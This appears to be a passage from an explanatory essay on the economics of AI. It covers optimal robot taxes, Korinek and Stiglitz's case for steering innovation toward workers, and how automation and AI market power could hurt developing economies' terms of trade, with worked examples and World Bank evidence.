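When a machine costs 0.5, the best robot tax keeps machines out and restores the old wage. The May 2025 version of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper sets this tax equal to the old wage minus the cost of a machine. But by the paper's first-order condition, that formula is right in this economy only while machines cost more than 0.444. Below that, workers do better if the government lets some machines in and taxes them. At a cost of 0.2, a tax of 0.1 gives workers about 1.30, roughly twice what they would earn with machines kept out. About 1.00 of that is tax revenue, so the tax is then mostly a way to redistribute income.

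The tax of 0.1 is a wasteful way to move income from owners to workers. It costs owners 2.06 and gives workers 1.10, so 47% of what owners lose never reaches workers. A tax on capital income would be better if it wasted less than that. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, the government also cares only about workers but can tax capital and labor separately. Its best long-run policy is to tax capital at a higher rate than labor and pay workers the difference.

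*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues for taxing automation even if transfers are not costly. When a firm replaces workers with machines, those workers spend less at other firms, and the firm has no reason to take this into account. A tax on profits doesn't help, because a firm that keeps 70% of its profits still chooses the level of automation that maximizes them. Basic income doesn't change that level either, but a tax on each automated task does. The case for the tax is much weaker if other spending replaces what the workers no longer spend, either because owners spend their gains or because the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep total spending steady.

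### What work offers besides pay

Technology also affects how much people enjoy their jobs. In the August 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz add a term to their model for meaning, status, social contact and control over one's schedule. Firms in the model ignore these benefits because people supply the same amount of labor whatever the job is like. Actual employers often have to pay more for unpleasant work, so they probably take these benefits into account more than the model implies, though less so where workers have few alternatives.

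If everyone received a basic income, extra pay would matter less to them, so steering should focus more on the quality of work. In the 2025 version, people can choose how much to work. As wages approach zero, people who would dislike even the first hour of work stop working, while those who enjoy it continue without pay. Innovation should then aim directly at well-being. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) reach the related conclusion that society should phase out work as labor loses value, starting with people who have low productivity and low job satisfaction.

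### Ways to steer

The tax rule is the most direct instrument, but Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that it would be hard to apply. They suggest several others:

- Governments could lower taxes on labor, the most heavily taxed factor, so that employers have less reason to replace people.
- Agencies that fund AI research could consider its likely effects on workers when choosing projects.
- Unions and works councils could have a say in which technologies their companies adopt.
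- Developers could get better guidance on how their products affect workers. Many already give up some profit to avoid building biased systems.

Worker representation could help even when steering is not meant to redistribute. In the 2021 draft, workers with specialized skills are more productive but also harder to replace, so they can bargain for higher pay. A firm may choose a less productive method to keep pay down, and Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that this is part of the reason fast-food restaurants use standardized procedures. Moving firms toward more specialized work could then raise both productivity and pay. Unions would still have little reason to protect people outside their companies, including customers who would benefit from cheaper goods.

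### Should a tax make production less efficient?

The classic argument against a robot tax comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government should preserve production efficiency even if all its taxes distort behavior. It should tax what people earn and buy, not the goods that firms use to make other goods, such as robots.

Their theorem requires the government to be able to tax every kind of labor at its own rate. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, explain why it fails when the government can see people's incomes but not their type of work. If the government gives a tax break to help routine workers, whose jobs robots can do, higher-paid workers can also get it by working fewer hours and earning the same income. A robot tax narrows the gap in hourly pay, which makes this less tempting and lets the government give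 routine workers more help. This argument depends on different kinds of workers being imperfect substitutes. Atkinson and Stiglitz showed in 1976 that production efficiency is still optimal if they are perfect substitutes.

The theorem therefore does not rule out steering, but the best robot tax appears to be small. Guerreiro and colleagues calculate a best rate of 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. The tax helps older routine workers who can no longer change occupation. Once they have retired, keeping it would only weaken young people's incentive to learn other skills. However, a future government would be tempted to break the promise to end the tax, because by then another generation would already have chosen which skills to learn.

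Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimate the best tax on robots using evidence on how industrial robots changed American wages at different income levels. Their April 2022 draft gives a range of 3.8% to 6.4%. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports a range of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value for the published version. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, since each additional robot may have less effect on inequality.

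These rates are far below those in the machine-labor example, where the best tax was 33% of a machine's cost at 0.5 and 50% at 0.2. The government in that example ignores owners and has no other way to help workers, whereas Costinot and Werning's government already has an income tax. The best rate for a country with a working tax system is probably closer to Costinot and Werning's, at least for industrial robots. AI is harder to judge because it may affect better-paid workers. If it mainly lowered the wages of well-paid office workers, it would narrow wage gaps, and the same method could lead to a subsidy instead of a tax.

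### Can anyone tell which AI helps workers?

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the best-known recent case for steering. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They sort innovations into those that augment labor, augment capital, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, and create new tasks. Only creating new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker by their definition. They think companies invest too little in pro-worker AI because of poor incentives, a tendency to stay on existing paths, and an ideology that favors automation. Their nine policy directions include tax reform, investment in health care and education, and intellectual property rights for workers' expertise.

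This definition differs from Korinek and Stiglitz's. They count the navigation system as labor-friendly, but it is ambiguous by Acemoglu and colleagues' standard because it brings in new drivers and makes experienced drivers' knowledge less valuable. Korinek and Stiglitz's planner would support the system if the new drivers were poorer and gained enough, while someone who wants to preserve expertise might not. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans shares the goal of more equal outcomes but objects to the whole idea of pro-worker AI, doubting that anyone knows what it is.

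Korinek and Stiglitz concede that the more fundamental an innovation is, the harder its effects are to predict. But they argue that people often have some idea of who will gain and lose, and that innovators may know when policymakers don't. A government could also promise to act once the effects are clear, which would give companies a reason to think about them in advance. But companies would have to believe the promise, and by then a successful technology may have powerful defenders.

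Acemoglu (2023) also replies, in *Distorted Innovation*, that although governments have often failed to pick winning technologies, they need no special foresight to correct a distortion they can measure, such as pollution. He argues that automation is distorted too, because wages can exceed what it costs society to employ someone. This supports taxing automation in general more than choosing between two AI products.

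Even a general tax needs a definition of what it covers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites doubts that governments can define or administer a robot tax. Both tasks are harder with software, because the same AI model can assist one worker and replace another. South Korea's so-called robot tax avoided the problem by reducing an existing tax incentive for investment in automation.

### Lost growth and foreign competition

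Steering may also slow growth. City Journal's *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* (2026) makes this objection to a progressive program, which it criticizes for risking the gains it hopes to share. Korinek and Stiglitz account for lost output, but their steering model has no growth, so the loss occurs only once. If steering reduced annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, output would be 2% lower after 20 years and 5% lower after 50. This is a good reason to prefer policies that redirect research over policies that discourage it. Costinot and Werning find that technological progress remains welcome even when the government can use only limited taxes, so even if a modest robot tax is justified, it does not follow that a country should try to stop automation.

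Foreign competition is harder to address with Korinek and Stiglitz's model, which describes a single economy without trade. If one country taxes machines, its exporters may lose customers to foreign firms that pay no such tax. The problem is smaller for services that people have to buy locally, such as nursing or child care, and for research subsidies, which don't raise firms' costs. A tax on using machines, wherever they were made, would at least avoid favoring imported machines over domestic ones. But a country that imports most of its AI has little influence over what foreign companies invent, and can mainly choose which of their products to use.

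## Why might AI set back developing economies?

The models described so far have one government, which can in principle tax the winners from AI and pay the losers. In their 2021 paper on development, Korinek and Stiglitz consider the case where the winners and losers live in different countries. Developing countries compete in the world economy largely by selling cheap labor and natural resources, and AI may reduce the value of both. They fear that this could stop poor countries from catching up with rich ones, or even undo much of the progress of the past fifty years.

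Korinek and Stiglitz are concerned with the route out of poverty that South Korea and other East Asian countries took. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea that its strength was growing rice, but it built factories instead. Like its neighbors, it began with simple goods that needed a lot of cheap labor, then used the income and experience to move on to more complex products. If automated factories elsewhere can make the simple goods for less, countries that have not yet taken this route may no longer be able to.

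### How a country can lose while the world gains

A country's *terms of trade* are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, a poor country has labor but no capital. It makes labor-intensive parts and exports all of them in exchange for consumer goods. World output is

*Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

where *K* is the world's capital, including people's skills, and *L* is its unskilled labor. Capital earns a share α of output and labor earns the rest. An innovation lets capital take over some of labor's tasks, which raises α. Firms adopt it only if it raises output, but labor then gets a smaller share of the larger total.

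Suppose the world has 200 units of capital and 100 units of labor, 40 of them in the poor country, and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 132.0 | 141.4 | +7.2% |
| Price of the poor country's exports | 0.792 | 0.707 | −10.7% |
| Poor country's income | 31.7 | 28.3 | −10.7% |
| Rich country's income | 100.3 | 113.1 | +12.8% |

Workers in the rich country take the same pay cut and lose 5.1 units in total. But the capital owners who gain 17.9 units also live there, so the government can tax them to compensate the workers. The poor country's government can't do the same because it has no capital owners with such gains to tax.

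A country that owns some capital may still gain. In this example, it breaks even if it owns 0.94 units of capital per unit of labor, a little under half the world average. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be among the winners because its economy has already moved beyond relying on cheap labor.

The loss may be temporary, because capital now earns more and its owners respond by investing. If they keep investing until the return falls back to its original level, the price of the poor country's exports rises to 0.947, about 20% higher than before the innovation. But labor can lose permanently if land or natural resources limit growth, as in the single-country model. Even a temporary loss could be disastrous for a country that sells textiles to buy food and whose workers already live close to subsistence.

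The model overstates the loss for most countries, because they don't export everything they make. If exports are a quarter of a country's output, a 10.7% fall in their price costs it about 2.7% of its income.

### Cheaper oil and expensive software

Resource-saving innovation works the same way. If natural resources earn 30% of world output and a new technology cuts that share to 25%, world output has to rise by a fifth for resource exporters to break even. Korinek and Stiglitz worry most about oil exporters that import their food. Algorithms that make transport more efficient would help the climate but reduce what these countries can afford to buy.

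Korinek and Stiglitz expected the demand for energy and resources to fall on balance, even though data centers use a lot of electricity. That now looks less certain. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* includes a projection that data centers' electricity use will double by 2030. Developing countries also mine several of the minerals that AI hardware requires. In Korinek and Stiglitz's own three-factor model, automation that replaces labor initially raises the income of resource owners, so automation that hurts a garment exporter can benefit a copper exporter.

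The remaining danger is market power. An AI system is expensive to develop but cheap to provide to each additional customer, so a single company can serve the whole world. Its users supply data that improve the product, which makes it harder for rivals to catch up. Research also tends to cluster in a few places. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore expect "superstar countries" as well as superstar firms, with most of the profits going to the countries where the leading companies are based.

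Suppose an AI service is worth 10 to a business in a poor country and costs 1 to provide. With strong competition, the price is close to 1 and the business keeps about 9. A foreign monopolist might charge 9, leaving the business with 1 and taking the profit of 8 abroad. The country still gains a little, so monopoly alone limits its benefit but doesn't make it poorer. It can become poorer if the foreign company displaces local firms that employed people and paid taxes there.

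Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI knowledge may be harder to obtain than earlier technical knowledge. Governments in rich countries paid for much of the basic research behind past technologies, and anyone could use that research. Private companies, however, own much of the expertise in AI. Poor countries could sell data, but Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this would make up for much of the lost income.

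### Why compensation stops at the border

In the example, the rich country could fully compensate the poor one by giving up 3.4 of the 12.9 units it gained. But there is no world government to make it do so, and the rich country's government answers to its own voters, including workers whose wages have just fallen. In the later paper with Schindler, Korinek and colleagues describe today's transfers between countries as "voluntary and limited." They would welcome a basic income for everyone in the world but regard it as a fantasy for now.

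Rich countries have some selfish reasons to help. Korinek and Stiglitz warn of a backlash if people in developing countries come to see globalization as a way of extracting money from them. Falling incomes in those countries would also increase pressure to migrate. However, these reasons may justify only enough help to prevent a crisis, which could be far less than full compensation.

### What poor countries could do themselves

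Redistribution within a poor country is difficult because many people work off the books and few have social insurance. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest taxing land and monopoly profits. Digital platforms could also make income easier to tax, since a ride-hailing app records every trip, while the tax office sees almost none of a taxi driver's cash fares. They also suggest having companies that receive government aid contribute shares to a public fund.

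Because taxes can raise only limited revenue, Korinek and Stiglitz put more weight on what people earn before taxes and transfers. Building roads or employing people to care for the elderly raises demand for less skilled workers and provides something useful. Mobile networks can bring the internet to places without cables. Education helps people use digital technology, but Korinek and colleagues don't think it can solve labor's falling share of income.

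Poor countries usually steer technology by choosing what to adopt rather than what to invent. Korinek and Stiglitz advise governments to favor technologies that use more labor, adapt them to local conditions and choose foreign investment with this in mind. As with a tax on machines, such steering is easier in services that people buy locally than in export industries.

Rich countries influence these choices even when they aren't trying to. Once a company develops a self-checkout machine to replace expensive cashiers, it can sell the machine cheaply where cashiers earn very little. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the economist Lant Pritchett's argument that immigration limits make this worse. These limits keep unskilled wages high in rich countries, which gives inventors a strong incentive to automate work that many people elsewhere would gladly do. Allowing more migration would weaken that incentive,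 but it could also lower wages for some workers in rich countries.

### What would need international agreement

Korinek and Stiglitz's international proposals mostly redistribute income, though some also steer innovation.

| Area | Proposal | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Divide multinationals' profits among countries by formula and set a minimum rate | Redistributes; higher taxes on capital may also steer innovation toward using labor |
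| Competition | Create a joint authority for developing countries | Redistributes monopoly profits to customers and smaller firms |
| Intellectual property | Give poor countries earlier access to patented inventions and fund more public research | Early access redistributes; public research can steer |
| Data | Make dominant firms share data and disclose key algorithms | Redistributes market power; may help local firms adapt AI |

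If taxable profits were divided among countries by sales alone, a company that makes 10% of its sales in a country would pay tax there on 10% of its worldwide profits. This is harder to manipulate than the present system, in which companies can shift profits through the prices their subsidiaries charge each other. But it could disadvantage poor countries, where a company may do much of its work but sell few of its products.

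Giving developing countries earlier access to patented technology would cost inventors little, because they earn most of their money in rich countries. But it would help less with AI than with medicines, since AI companies can rely on secrecy instead of patents, which is why the proposals on data and disclosure matter.

Most of these proposals face the same obstacle as compensation, because the countries that would have to agree to them profit from the current rules. The joint competition authority is a partial exception, since developing countries could create it among themselves and a company might hesitate to leave all of their markets at once. The European Union already has this kind of leverage over American technology companies.

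### What has happened so far

Early figures on jobs look reassuring for poor countries. *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank's summary of its report, states that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The shares of jobs it could make more productive are closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%. The World Bank also cites a study of online job postings in 84 economies, which found that ChatGPT's release reduced postings for easily replaced roles in high-income countries. The effect elsewhere was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

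A poor country can lose from AI that nobody there uses, so these figures don't refute Korinek and Stiglitz. A garment worker whose job is safe from automation will still earn less if automated factories abroad push down the price of garments. Export prices would be a better test of their argument than the number of jobs exposed to AI.

Outsourced office work is a closer test of the argument, because foreign customers can replace it directly with AI. The World Bank reports that generative AI has cut monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that are most exposed to AI and readily replaced by it. Hiring slowed more at firms with international ties than at purely local ones, as one would expect if foreign companies were automating work they used to send abroad.

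Few people do such work, but it can contribute much more to economic growth than to employment. Outsourcing employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz suggested call centers as a possible new specialty for developing countries, but they also warned that work that is easy to outsource may be easy to automate, and so far the warning looks more accurate.

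The evidence on market power is mixed. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, control the most advanced models. But developers elsewhere can avoid paying billions to build their own by adapting open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Regional examples include Southeast Asia's SEA-LION and Latin America's Latam-GPT. In the earlier example, a good open model would push the price of the service toward 1 and leave most of the benefit with the local business. The World Bank warns that this opportunity may not last, since the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

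### The case for catching up

The World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries make a century's progress in a decade. Training enough doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers takes generations, but AI could make some of their expertise available much sooner, even through a voice call on a basic phone. If AI mainly improves services that a country's own people use, the country gains without pushing down the price of its exports. The country that lost 2.7% of its income through lower export prices could make up for it with a 3% rise in domestic productivity.

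Korinek and Stiglitz saw much of this potential themselves. They expected algorithms to help farmers choose crops and respond to local weather, and online markets to let them bypass middlemen who take much of the profit. They also hoped AI would improve health care and education, but thought governments would have to pay for it because most local providers are too small to do so.

Some evidence now supports these hopes. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to invest up to a third more in their farms and saved others as much as $560 each. Kenya's courts used AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, which helped reduce a large backlog.

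The effects of AI also depend heavily on the user and the setting. An AI adviser in Kenya helped small businesses that were already doing well but made weaker ones perform worse, because their owners more often followed generic advice that didn't suit them. A medical tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its developers had trained it on data from rich countries. Only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

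Unequal access is another problem, even though AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Poorer countries adopted steam engines about 80 years after rich ones and computers about 20 years after, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its release. But by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. Differences in the jobs people do explain only a small part of that gap. Almost a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity.

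The World Bank's growth projections suggest that poor countries could gain from AI but catch up with rich ones more slowly. In the most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in emerging and developing economies, and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones. The poorer group's growth lead would shrink from 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points. These projections assume adoption stays at current rates, so poor countries could do better if they adopted AI faster.
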